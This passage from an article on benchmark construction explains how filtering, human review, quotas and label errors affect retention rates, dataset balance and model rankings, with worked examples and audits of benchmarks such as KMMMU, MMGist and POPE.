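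The abstract filter removed the most drafts, but the filter against guessing rejected a larger share of those that reached it, nearly four in five. These rates depend on the order of the filters. The web-search filter removed nothing, perhaps because earlier filters had already removed the questions it would have rejected. If it had run first, it might have had one of the highest rejection rates.

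Only the filter that gives a model the evidence tests the gold answer directly, and it removed just 2.7% of all drafts. The filters against memory and guessing drop questions that a model gets right, so they probably raised the share of wrong gold answers among the questions that remained. The filters together removed 98% of the drafts, yet human reviewers still rejected 536 of the 1,036 questions they read, mainly because the paper contradicted the gold answer, no single page was enough to answer the question, or the answer was too open-ended to grade. If those 1,036 were all the questions that survived the filters, the model had drafted about 44,000 and the benchmark kept 1.1% of them.

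### Two reviews that both keep 78%

A simple model of review shows what a retention rate leaves out. Suppose reviewers only accept or reject. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *d* the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch, and *a* the share of good drafts that they wrongly reject. The kept items are the faulty drafts that slip through plus the good drafts that survive:

retention = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)

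The remaining error is the faulty part of that sum:

remaining error = *e*(1 − *d*) / retention

Two teams each review 1,000 drafts:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 200 (*e* = 20%) | 300 (*e* = 30%) |
| Faulty drafts caught | 180 (*d* = 90%) | 180 (*d* = 60%) |
| Good drafts wrongly rejected | 40 (*a* = 5%) | 40 (*a* = 5.7%) |
| Items kept | 780 | 780 |
| Faulty items kept | 20 | 120 |
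| Retention | 78% | 78% |
| Remaining error | 2.6% | 15.4% |

Team B's benchmark has six times as many faulty items as Team A's. Both teams reject 180 faulty drafts and 40 good ones, so checking the rejected items would not reveal this difference. A fresh check of 100 kept items from each team would find about three faults for Team A and 15 for Team B.

A high retention rate is a good sign only if the drafts were good. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts are faulty, and reviewers reject 5 and correct none. They remove at most 5 faulty drafts, so at least 15 of the 95 kept items (16%) are faulty.

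A review as poor as Team B's is realistic, given how many of the planted errors in the emissions tables crowdworkers missed. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), annotators recorded whether papers about datasets contained particular information. After human quality checks, a second look at 100 of these annotations found that 26% were still wrong. The second look relied on output from GPT-4.1 mini, so anchoring may account for some of the disagreement.

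*OmniVCBench* kept 76.7% of its drafted questions about figures from research papers after human review, close to the 78% in the worked cases. Three PhD-level cell biologists judged the 7,923 drafts without seeing one another's verdicts, and a question was kept only if all three approved it. They all accepted 6,077, all rejected 1,303 and split on 543. Their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.86), but all three could still have accepted the same faulty questions.

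In a separate test, three other cell biologists answered 300 of the finished *OmniVCBench* questions in a six-option format without seeing the answer key, and they matched it on 55%, 71% and 75%. Low scores alone are weak evidence that the key is wrong, because the questions are hard and the wrong options come from real mistakes by models. But two of the biologists chose the same option on 249 of the 283 questions that all three answered, and one of those two matched the key on only 214 questions in total. So on at least 35 questions (12%), both chose the same option and that option didn't match the key. They may have misread the same figures, or the key may be wrong or incomplete. If the key is wrong or incomplete in most of these cases, *OmniVCBench* is closer to Team B than to Team A.

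### Items that reviewers correct and keep

Most review teams repair some items and reject others. Repairs raise retention without necessarily reducing the errors the team misses. If Teams A and B corrected every faulty draft they caught instead of rejecting it, both would keep 960 of their 1,000 items, a retention rate of 96%. That is close to the 96.7% from the validation of the symbol benchmark with the pineapple item. Team A's kept items would include 20 faulty ones (2.1%), and Team B's would include 120 (12.5%).

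Corrections can also be wrong. If one in ten of Team A's 180 corrections introduced a new fault, its remaining error would rise from 2.1% to 4.0%, but its retention rate would not change.

A retention rate can change substantially depending on whether corrected items count as kept. For *PhysAlign* (2026), a benchmark of physics reasoning, a model screened 5,594 drafted questions. It approved 3,370, rejected 1,128, marked 1,089 for further review and failed to finish seven. The team set aside 29 of the approved questions as risky and kept 3,341, or 59.7% of the drafts. People later approved revised versions of all 1,089, but the team put these in a separate pool. Counting them as kept would raise the rate to 79.2%.

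The gap is wider in DRPixelBench, where reviewers accepted 107 of 1,036 questions as generated and 393 after editing. The 10.3% accepted unchanged describes the drafting model, while the 48.3% accepted overall is the yield of the whole process. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, reviewers could send an item back to its author, and the published counts include a returned item only once, in the round it passed. The 15.1% retention rate therefore includes repaired items, but the counts don't show how many.

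A retention rate can mean almost nothing when people rewrite many of the items they keep. For *DisastQA* (2026), a set of questions about written passages on disaster management, people revised 35% of the model's multiple-choice questions and 80% to 100% of its gold answers to open-ended ones. A team could report that it kept every open-ended item even after revising most or all of the answers.

Repairing tasks also makes it easy to count some of them twice. *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, reports 140 triggers for a rewrite and 130 accepted rewrites, and notes that these events overlap. Subtracting both numbers from the pool would remove some tasks twice. *ASTERISM* (2026), which tests whether models look at every image they receive, avoids the problem with a table that gives each source item exactly one outcome, either kept or removed for a stated reason. Rewritten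 items are counted as new items in their own column, so the totals for every source add up.

### What to report beside the rate

To interpret a retention rate, readers need the number of items at every stage, counted in the same unit from the raw pool onward, with a reason for each loss. They also need the number of items that people corrected or added. Measuring the error that remains requires a fresh audit of the finished items, because these counts don't show it.

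*BenchBench* (2026), a study of benchmarks that models write, reports both a retention rate and a rate of flawed items. Filtering kept 14,893 of 16,669 generated items (89.3%). In a separate audit of 146 items, at least one of two raters found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.5% to 7.8%). The raters agreed on 97.3% of the items, so they both flagged only one of the five. Counting only items that both raters flagged would lower the estimate to 0.7%.

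*VIRA-Bench* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models understand short clips of online tutoring, comes closest to a full account. GPT-5 drafted 2,400 questions. Format and duplicate checks left 2,260, a blind run with two models left 2,020, and checks of difficulty and of the answers against the evidence left 1,326. Three experts then audited 360 of these, accepting 340 unchanged, revising 16 and removing four. The final benchmark has 1,322 questions, or 55.1% of the drafts.

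Wang, Gu and colleagues estimate a defect rate of 1.1% from the four removals (95% interval 0.4% to 2.8%) and conclude that fewer than 37 defective questions should remain. They chose 60 of the 360 audited questions because those looked risky, so the other 300, drawn at random within each question type, give a better estimate. Experts removed two of these 300 (0.7%, interval 0.2% to 2.4%) and revised ten. At that revision rate, about 30 of the 966 unaudited questions would need similar changes, usually to wording or options.

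The auditors could see the gold answers, so the audit may understate the number of wrong labels. Three experts, who may have been the auditors, also answered 200 of the questions themselves, and their majority vote matched the gold answer on 91.0%. Some of the other 9% will be the experts' own mistakes, but 9% is a more cautious upper limit on the share of wrong labels than 2.8%.

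## What does the pipeline do to the balance of the dataset?

A benchmark's balance is how its items are spread over subjects, answer types, difficulty levels and sources. The headline score is usually an average over all items, so a subject with a third of the items gets a third of the weight. Keyword lists narrow the topics at the start, and every later stage that rejects items can shift the mix again.

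Suppose a category has share *p* of the items entering a stage, and the stage keeps a fraction *r* of them. Its new share is

*p* × *r* / (the sum of *p* × *r* over all categories)

Suppose a dataset has two categories of equal size, and the pipeline keeps 80% of one and 20% of the other. The kept items are 40% and 10% of the original set, so the categories make up 80% and 20% of the final set. Retention rates of 8% and 2% give the same split. A harsh filter therefore doesn't change the balance if it is equally harsh on every category. Guo's formula for wrong labels is the same calculation, with faulty and sound items as the two categories.

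In *DisasterVQA*, uneven rejection turned equal numbers of yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended drafts into shares of 49%, 38% and 13%.

### KMMMU: 68,214 exam questions cut to 3,466

The questions in *KMMMU* come from Korean civil service tests, 252 technical certification exams, olympiads and a recruitment exam for public bodies. Five annotators checked the digitised questions against the original documents, which left a verified pool of 68,214. The team then ran four models one after another and removed whatever each one answered correctly:

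| Filter model | Questions entering | Removed | Left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 68,214 | 18,309 | 49,905 | 73.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 49,905 | 8,390 | 41,515 | 83.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41,515 | 18,368 | 23,147 | 55.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23,147 | 19,681 | 3,466 | 15.0% |

This is a failure filter that keeps 5.1% of the pool, so it can concentrate label errors as well as change the mix. The team checked the mix by comparing embeddings. They turned the text of each question into an embedding, compressed the embeddings to three dimensions, and compared the pool with the finished benchmark along each one. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

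KL = sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of the two distributions at each point. The three values were 0.118, 0.146 and 0.144. The team calls these low and concludes that filtering made the questions harder without strongly distorting the original mix.

A KL divergence of 0.144 can reflect a large imbalance. For example, two equal categories that become 75% and 25% give this value (with natural logarithms, as above), which happens when one category is retained three times as often as the other. A random sample of 3,466 questions would give only about 0.007 if each dimension were divided into 50 bins. So the check detected a shift well beyond chance, although the main clusters of topics are still there.

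An embedding comparison of this kind can also miss changes altogether:

- It covers only the question text. More than two-thirds of the finished items (68.75%) have text inside the image, which the embeddings leave out, as they do the answer format.
- It treats each dimension separately. Picture four equal topics at the corners of a square. If a filter removes two opposite corners, each axis still has half of the items at either end, so the KL divergence is zero on both, although half of the topics are gone.
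- It barely registers small categories. Losing a topic that made up 1% of the pool changes the KL divergence by about 0.01.

A table of disciplines before and after filtering would have been more direct, but the published discipline counts cover only the finished benchmark. They do allow the calculation for one further step. The team also released KMMMU-Adv, the 627 questions that three more models all got wrong. The counts for it below follow from the published accuracies in each discipline:

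| Discipline | Full benchmark | Hard subset | Share kept | Share of benchmark | Share of hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1,229 | 235 | 19% | 35.5% | 37.5% |
| Natural sciences | 823 | 154 | 19% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Computing | 324 | 57 | 18% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Business and public administration | 303 | 35 | 12% | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| Social sciences | 254 | 36 | 14% | 7.3% | 5.7% |
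| Mathematics and statistics | 227 | 29 | 13% | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| General | 123 | 38 | 31% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| Law and ethics | 104 | 18 | 17% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Arts and design | 79 | 25 | 32% | 2.3% | 4.0% |

The shares of the two largest disciplines hardly changed, but the share of "general" questions, many of them linguistic puzzles, nearly doubled, and the share of business questions fell by a third. Questions that depend on Korean law, institutions or culture rose from 8.7% to 12.1%. The balance could have shifted in the same way, and by more, when the 68,214 questions were reduced to 3,466.

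### MMGist: 18 benchmarks and three filters

*MMGist* started with 23,250 items from 18 existing benchmarks. Its blind run removed 9,465 items, the filter for items that are too easy removed 4,954, and the search for anomalies removed 1,569. The remaining 7,262 items are 31.2% of the original pool.

Retention varied sixfold between sources. The pipeline kept 96.0% of the items from ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to be too hard for models, and 15.7% of those from MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge. If the two had started with equal numbers of items, ZeroBench would have made up 86% of their combined total after filtering. The reasons for rejection also differed. Many MMMU items failed the blind run because models got 51.2% of the questions right from the text alone. The second filter removed 74.1% of the remaining items from CountBench, which asks how many objects a picture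 shows, because they were too easy.

The first two filters removed easy items, and the third removed mostly hard ones. The team ran twelve models on the pool of 23,250 items and found 695 that no model solved. Reviewers found faults in 27.8% of these, or about 193. Deleting all 695 would have removed the faulty items but also about 500 hard ones in which reviewers found no fault. The team instead used five warning signs, such as a majority answer that differs from the gold label, to flag 5,477 items. Five models then checked the flagged items in two rounds, and people reviewed those that at least three models marked as faulty.

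Scores fell by an average of 20.3 points across 27 models, but not evenly:

| Capability | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 72.9 | 40.3 | −32.6 |
| Visual logic | 31.1 | 22.5 | −8.6 |

Models lost 25.4 points on diagrams and documents, and 22.5 on science and mathematics. They had seemed strong in expert knowledge partly because they could answer many of the questions in that category from the text alone.

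The rankings changed little. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, and 21 of the 27 models moved by at most one place. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped four places and GPT-5 dropped three. Haiku was one of the five models used in the blind run. Of the other four, two rose, one fell and one kept its place, so the blind run did not consistently lower the rankings of the models used in it.

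The comparison can't show how uneven retention affected the rankings, because it uses a benchmark-level average across all 18 benchmarks. This suggests that each benchmark counts equally, in which case one that kept 96% of its items has the same weight as one that kept 16%.

The team also reports that the benchmark separates models 78% better, based on the rise in the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean). The mean fell from 62.0 to 41.7, which alone would raise the coefficient by almost half. The standard deviation grew by about 20%, as did the gap between the top five and bottom five models, from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

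### Answers and difficulty

Filters can unbalance the answers as well as the subjects. Suppose a pool has 500 items with the answer "yes" and 500 with the answer "no". Models that can't see the picture tend to guess "yes", so a filter that drops the items they answer correctly keeps 70% of the "yes" items and 90% of the "no" items. That leaves 350 and 450, and a model that always answers "no" scores 56%. Builders who balanced the answers when they drafted the items need to count them again after the last filter.

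Lucky guesses similarly shift the balance of answer formats. Phi-3.5-Vision removed 27% of the *KMMMU* pool, about what random guessing would remove from four-option questions. If none of the four filter models can solve a four-option question and they guess independently, it passes all four filters 0.75⁴ = 32% of the time. A question that asks for a number and that no model can solve almost always passes, so the filters would about triple the ratio of numerical to multiple-choice questions among the unsolved ones.

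This also affects the balance of subjects, because question formats are not spread evenly across them. Natural sciences supply about three-quarters of the numerical questions in the finished benchmark, while 96% of the engineering questions are multiple choice with a single answer. Some of the difference in retention rates between disciplines may therefore come from guessing. Having models attempt each question several times, as in MMMU-Pro, would reduce the problem.

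Here too, the models used to select hard items are at a disadvantage. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, one of the three used to select the hard subset, ranked first of 17 open-weight models on the full *KMMMU* (42.1%) but came last on the subset (7.7%).

### Quotas, equal cells and refilling

The most common remedy is a quota, a fixed number of items for each category. *LithoBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tests models on identifying and interpreting rocks in satellite images. A model scored the quality of 240,513 draft questions, which covered five levels of skill, from identifying a rock to reasoning about its geological history. Explanation and reasoning questions averaged 8.08 out of 10 and application questions 7.70, so a single cut-off would probably have favoured explanation and reasoning. The team instead set a quota of 800 multiple-choice and 1,200 open-ended questions at each level.

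The quotas compete for material, because each image may appear only once. At every step, the selection program calculates a "pressure" for each unfinished group:

pressure = places still to fill / candidates still available

A group that needs 300 more questions and has 400 candidates has a pressure of 0.75, while one that needs 500 and has 10,000 candidates has a pressure of 0.05. The program fills the first group before the second, which could otherwise use up the images the first group needs.

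The quotas in *LithoBench* do not balance rock types or difficulty. The dataset has no fixed number for each rock type, and sandy rocks, crushed stone and diorite are more common than the rest. GPT-5.4, which drafted the questions, and Qwen3.5-397B, which did not, each missed 12 of the 3,200 multiple-choice questions at the four higher levels, but GPT-5.4 missed 268 of the 800 identification questions. Although each level supplies a fifth of the multiple-choice score, identification accounts for almost all of the difference between strong models.

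Equal cells extend the idea to two or more properties at once. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark*, combined three kinds of reasoning with five kinds of document, such as receipts and forms, and put 100 items in each of the 15 cells. Deductive items apply a visible rule to a case, inductive items infer a rule from examples, and abductive items work back from a result to a missing fact. The three kinds passed human review at very different rates:

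| Reasoning | Drafts generated | Passed review | Pass rate | Used | Passed but unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 3,052 | 688 | 22.5% | 500 | 188 |
| Inductive | 1,650 | 824 | 49.9% | 500 | 324 |
| Abductive | 2,950 | 814 | 27.6% | 500 | 314 |

If the team had drafted equal numbers of inductive and deductive items, half of the accepted items would have been inductive. Instead, it drafted nearly twice as many deductive items as inductive ones, which is a form of refilling. It then dropped 826 verified items, more than a third of those that passed, to make the cells equal in size.

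Refilling can affect scores if the extra items come from a different process. A model's score on the thin sub-tasks of Li, Kuang and colleagues' symbol benchmark, for example, may partly reflect the fact that a language model wrote some of the items. Something similar can happen in cells of equal size. In *OCR-MetaReasoning*, all 201 edited or rebuilt images belong to abductive items, where they make up 40%. Answer format may also matter. The top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 95.2% on decimal answers and 77.0% on structured ones with several fields. If structured answers are more common among deductive items, they could explain part of why models did worst on deduction.

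### Averages over categories and over items

Builders can also keep the mix of items and change how the scores are weighted. Averaging over categories instead of items gives each category equal weight, whatever its size. The *KMMMU* tables describe overall accuracy as an average across disciplines, but the printed numbers match an average over items. By that measure, Llama 4 Maverick leads Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking by 39.0% to 37.8%. Averaged over the nine disciplines, the two are nearly level, at 38.7% and 38.8%. Maverick's lead comes largely from engineering, which supplies more than a third of the items and where Maverick scores six points higher.

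*MMGist* reports both averages. GPT-5 ranks sixth by items and eighth by capabilities, because it does well on expert knowledge and less well on diagrams and spatial questions. The two rankings still have a correlation of 0.98.

Weighting also helps when comparing groups of questions that are spread unevenly across disciplines. More than half of the Korean-specific questions are about business, public administration, law or ethics. VARCO-VISION-2.0-14B, a Korean model, scored 1.6 points lower on Korean-specific questions than on the others. The gap grew to 4.2 points when the KMMMU team compared the two kinds of question within each discipline and weighted the results by discipline size.

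Weighting categories equally makes a score less precise when some of them are small. For a model with 40% accuracy in every discipline, the 95% margin of error on *KMMMU* is 1.6 points for the average over items and 2.3 for the average over disciplines. The average over disciplines is only as precise as an average over 1,700 evenly spread items, half of what the team collected. Scores for single categories are much less precise. Gemini 3 Pro's 51% on arts and design in the hard subset is based on 25 questions, so its margin of error is about 19 points either way.

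Giving every cell the same number of items prevents very small groups, but the cells can still be too small for precise scores. With 100 items in a cell, a model that scores 65% has a margin of error of about nine points. Reducing that to three points would take about 970 items per cell, or more than 14,000 for the 15 cells of *OCR-MetaReasoning*. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between many categories and precise scores for each.

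Equal cells are also unrealistic, as Li, Wu and Chang acknowledge, because nobody's documents are one-fifth receipts and one-fifth posters. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 (at its medium reasoning setting) by 89.3 to 87.7 on the balanced set. For a user whose documents are 80% posters, web pages and infographics and 5% each of the other four kinds, the weighted scores would be 79.5 and 80.1. The reversal is well within the margin of error, but both scores drop by eight to ten points. Users can calculate this for their own mix only if the benchmark's builders publish scores and item counts for each category.

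## How many gold labels are wrong, and does it change the rankings?

Once a benchmark is public, other researchers can check its gold labels by relabelling every item, reviewing only the items where models' answers differ from the label, or inferring likely errors from the pattern of answers across many models. These methods can give quite different error rates for the same benchmark. The effect on rankings depends less on the error rate than on which models the errors favour.

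### Relabelling every item

POPE, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 photographs from MSCOCO, an older dataset whose annotators marked 80 kinds of object. For each photograph, POPE asks about three objects that MSCOCO lists (gold label "yes") and three that it doesn't (gold label "no"). POPE has three versions of 3,000 questions each, which share their "yes" questions. The absent objects are random in one version, common ones in the popular version, and ones that often appear alongside the pictured objects in the adversarial version.

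Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all of these questions as yes, no or ambiguous:

| POPE's gold label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (all versions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random version | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular version | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial version | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Across the whole benchmark, 5.5% of labels are wrong and another 9.1% are ambiguous. Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from lookalikes, such as a scooter marked as a motorcycle or parsley marked as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels come from objects that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions that MSCOCO's annotators applied inconsistently, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

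Relabelling can find errors of any kind, but it misses those that the new annotators repeat, and the measured error rate depends on their instructions. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators relabelling ImageNet to mark every visible object. They dropped this rule because the labels then depended on how hard each person looked for objects a few dozen pixels wide. Under the final rules, about 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the photographs showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

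### Checking the items where models reject the label

Relabelling everything is expensive, so some auditors check only the items where models disagree with the gold label. Mohammad and Younis (2026) did this for POPE and other sets of questions about objects in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, a study of how to choose a model for a new task. They ran 30 open models and picked the items that at least 27 of them answered against the label. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the 30, then looked at the pictures for these items and a random sample of the others, and judged whether the object was there without seeing the label or the models' answers.

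Of POPE's 9,000 questions (counting the shared "yes" questions three times), 340 met the criterion, and Claude contradicted the gold label on 296. A person who checked a few of these agreed with Claude on all eight that could be decided. The 296 are 3.3% of the benchmark, but Mohammad and Younis estimate that 8.5% of the labels are wrong. They describe nearly one question in ten as wrong or ambiguous, since some cases, such as a dining table under plates, have no clear answer.

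Most of the 8.5% is extrapolated from the random sample. Claude disputed 5 of the 92 sampled labels it could decide, or 5.4%, which implies about 470 errors among the 8,660 POPE questions outside the 340. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 92 is 2.3% to 12.1%, so the rate for all of POPE could be anywhere from 5.5% to 15%. *RePOPE* found 5.5% of labels wrong and 14.6% wrong or ambiguous, and both figures fit in this range.

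If *RePOPE* is right, about 495 of the 9,000 labels are wrong, so the 296 labels would be at most 60% of the wrong ones. The method misses any wrong label that more than three of the 30 models accepted.

Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, screened 33 existing datasets to build a cleaned collection called DatBench. They ran 27 open models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, then had GPT-5.2 check every item that all 27 got wrong, together with its gold label. They discarded any item that GPT-5.2 flagged for a wrong label, an ambiguous question or insufficient image resolution, which removed 3.0% of the total.

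They report that up to 42% of the items in some datasets are mislabelled or ambiguous. That figure is for a whole group of datasets on spatial reasoning, where they discarded 3,560 of 8,462 items. Nearly all of these came from two parts of MME-RealWorld, a benchmark of detailed real-world scenes:

| Part of MME-RealWorld | Items | Discarded | Flagged as wrong label | Flagged as ambiguous | Flagged as low resolution |
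|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 5,004 | 2,198 (43.9%) | 1,723 | 2,076 | 759 |
| Video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,342 (49.8%) | 898 | 1,197 | 1,015 |

Joshi and colleagues mainly blame low resolution, but GPT-5.2 raised the low-resolution flag for only about a third of the discarded driving items. The flags overlap and don't separate wrong labels from unreadable images very well, because the prompt told GPT-5.2 to also raise the wrong-label flag for unreadable images, ambiguous questions and any case where it was in doubt. An unknown number of the 1,723 driving items therefore have correct labels.

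This policy discards many good items, which Joshi and colleagues accept because they have plenty to spare. GPT-5.2 rejected about 71% of the items that all the models failed, whereas the human reviewers of *MMGist* found faults in only 27.8% of its unsolved items. The screen also misses wrong labels, because a mislabelled item never reaches GPT-5.2 if even one of the 27 models gives an answer that matches the wrong label. If each model independently had a 5% chance of doing so, only 25% of the mislabelled items would reach GPT-5.2.

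Joshi and colleagues also ran the 27 models without the images and counted 54% of all items as solvable that way. The share was 72% for general questions, 48% for both mathematics and charts, and 19% for spatial reasoning. The 72% is probably too high, because an item from a dataset with open-ended answers counted as solvable if any one of the 27 models got it right. This rule covered VQA v2, which makes up 97% of the general group, even though many of its questions have yes/no answers that at least one of 27 guessing models would nearly always get right. Without the general group, the share is 38%.

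### The MMStar audit

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models (InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5 nano) on MMStar's 1,500 four-option questions, with and without the pictures. They were looking for wrong labels and for questions that models can answer blind, although MMStar's builders had already used a blind run.

On 303 questions (20.2%), the models were exactly as accurate without the picture as with it. Some such ties occur by chance, so the team shuffled the results without the picture among the questions 999 times and counted the ties each time. The average was 17.0%, and no shuffle reached 20.2%. The excess of 3.2 percentage points, about 48 questions, is largest in mathematics and in science and technology, where models may be able to answer from knowledge instead of the picture. All three models were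 wrong both with and without the picture on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without it on only 26, so the 20.2% is not the share of questions that models can answer without the picture.

On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer chose the same non-gold option. The share was highest in fine-grained perception, at 14.4%. Such agreement is strong evidence against a label only if the models make independent mistakes. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling. If all three misread the same small detail in a picture, their answers would look the same as if the label were wrong. Wrong labels could also account for part of the overlap in wrong answers.

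Degtiarev and colleagues call the 134 questions candidates for human review. The true number of wrong labels could be lower because some of the questions are just hard, or higher because the check misses wrong labels when the three models disagree with each other. An earlier version of the software, which copied gold labels into some of the models' answers, found only 12 such questions.

Agreement is weaker evidence on yes/no questions. The team's tests on a yes/no benchmark were unreliable, and they limit their conclusions to four-option questions.

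### Errors in the pattern of answers

With enough models, an auditor can also compare how weak and strong ones answer. If 5% of the weakest models and 40% of the strongest give the gold answer, the item is probably just hard, but if those percentages are reversed, the label is suspicious.

Land and Bikel turned this into a statistical test in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven text benchmarks. Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a curve for the probability that a model gives the gold answer:

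P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

*b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the curve changes with ability, and *c* and *d* are the probabilities that a very weak model and a very strong model give the gold answer. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, which assumes that very strong models never give the gold answer. They flagged an item if the second fit matched the responses better.

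The test flagged 874 of 19,164 items (4.6%). GPT-5.4 then checked the labels by comparing other models' arguments for the competing answers. Excluding matters of taste, it judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels wrong. It judged 81% of all flagged labels wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. That 3% is about 550 labels, so the test found only somewhat more than half of the labels that GPT-5.4 judged wrong or subjective.

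The test can also flag correctly labelled items. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written graduate-level science questions. On these, weak models seem to guess at random while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel assumed that the GPQA labels were right, so some of the six could be real errors. The test also needs many models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, 98% of the labels were wrong when all 114 models took part, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Even with 114 models, it can't detect a wrong label that nearly all of them accept.

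### Errors copied from older datasets

Many wrong labels come from the older datasets that benchmarks are built on. POPE's builders turned MSCOCO labels into questions without rechecking the photographs, so POPE inherited MSCOCO's errors. Land and Bikel found the same problem in text benchmarks. Errors in GSM8K (school mathematics) and in the answer key of MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants of one question. Land and Bikel's test flagged 14 of 97 items in a part of JudgeBench that takes its answers from MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench's builders had already rechecked those answers with a program and a model and dropped the cases where the two disagreed.

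Rewriting an old dataset with a model doesn't reliably remove its errors. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates new questions and answers from existing images and their transcriptions. A substantial part of the errors in the generated data came from the source data. The model corrected a faulty transcription when the image clearly contradicted it, but otherwise copied the mistake.

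Copied errors also make results from different benchmarks less independent. If a model does well on three benchmarks that all use MSCOCO labels, the same wrong labels could be raising its score on all three.

### What random errors do to scores

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no items, 100 of them with a wrong gold label, and that these errors have nothing to do with what the models find hard. A model scores a point when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong. If its true accuracy is *p* and the label error rate is *e*, its expected score is

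*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

A model that is right on 95% of items scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. One that is right on 90% scores 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 82%. A perfect model would score 90%.

Suppose two models answer 95% and 90% of two-option questions correctly, and 10% of the gold labels are wrong at random. The better model stays ahead, but its measured lead shrinks from five points to four, because random label errors at rate *e* multiply every gap by 1 − 2*e*. If the two models make independent mistakes, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 440 items with clean labels and about 680 with these errors. With four options, a wrong answer matches a wrong label only about a third of the time, so the models would score 85.7% and 81.3%.

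Random errors can change the order of two models only by chance, and this becomes less likely as the benchmark grows. In practice, correcting labels often changes scores a lot but rankings only a little. On questions about OpenImages photographs, Mohammad and Younis found that removing the flagged items cut the error rate of InternVL3-14B from 31.2% to 21.4% and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 18.4% to 9.1%, so the gap between them hardly changed. On ImageNet-Hard, corrections raised the best model's score in Guo's study from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the old and new rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, meaning about one pair of models in 20 swapped order.

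### When errors favour some models

Wrong labels are not always random, and a model that shares the original annotators' mistakes gains from them much as a drafting model does. Take the two models above, and suppose that 60 of the weaker model's 100 mistakes fall on the 100 mislabelled items instead of the ten expected by chance:

| Out of 1,000 yes/no items | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
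| Truly right | 950 | 900 |
| Right, and the label is right | 855 | 860 |
| Wrong, and the label is wrong too | 5 | 60 |
| Score | 86% | 92% |

The weaker model now leads by six points, although the label error rate is still 10%. It would tie with the stronger model once 30 of its mistakes were on mislabelled items. Adding more items of the same kind wouldn't correct the ranking, because the label errors would keep favouring the same model.

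Something close to this happened on POPE. Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 open models on the original labels and then on the corrected ones, without the ambiguous questions. They used F1, which combines precision and recall, to score the "yes" answers. These are some of the averages over the three versions:

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on original labels (rank) | F1 on corrected labels (rank) |
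|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 53.8% | 89.4 (5) | 90.6 (15) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

The Spearman correlation between the rankings of all 17 models before and after the corrections to POPE is 0.00, so a model's original rank did not predict its corrected rank. Most of the wrong labels were "yes", which favoured models that answer "yes" readily. InternVL2.5-78B appeared to miss 254 of the 1,500 objects that POPE counts as present, but at least 176 of those misses were on questions with a wrong or ambiguous label. InternVL2.5-26B appeared to miss only 98 because it answers "yes" so often.

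Wrong labels don't fully explain the change in rankings, because removing the ambiguous questions also contributed. The original scores were within 4.4 points of each other, so any ranking is fragile. Rankings by precision or recall alone stayed roughly the same. The change in labels mainly affected how much a tendency to answer "yes" helped a model's score.

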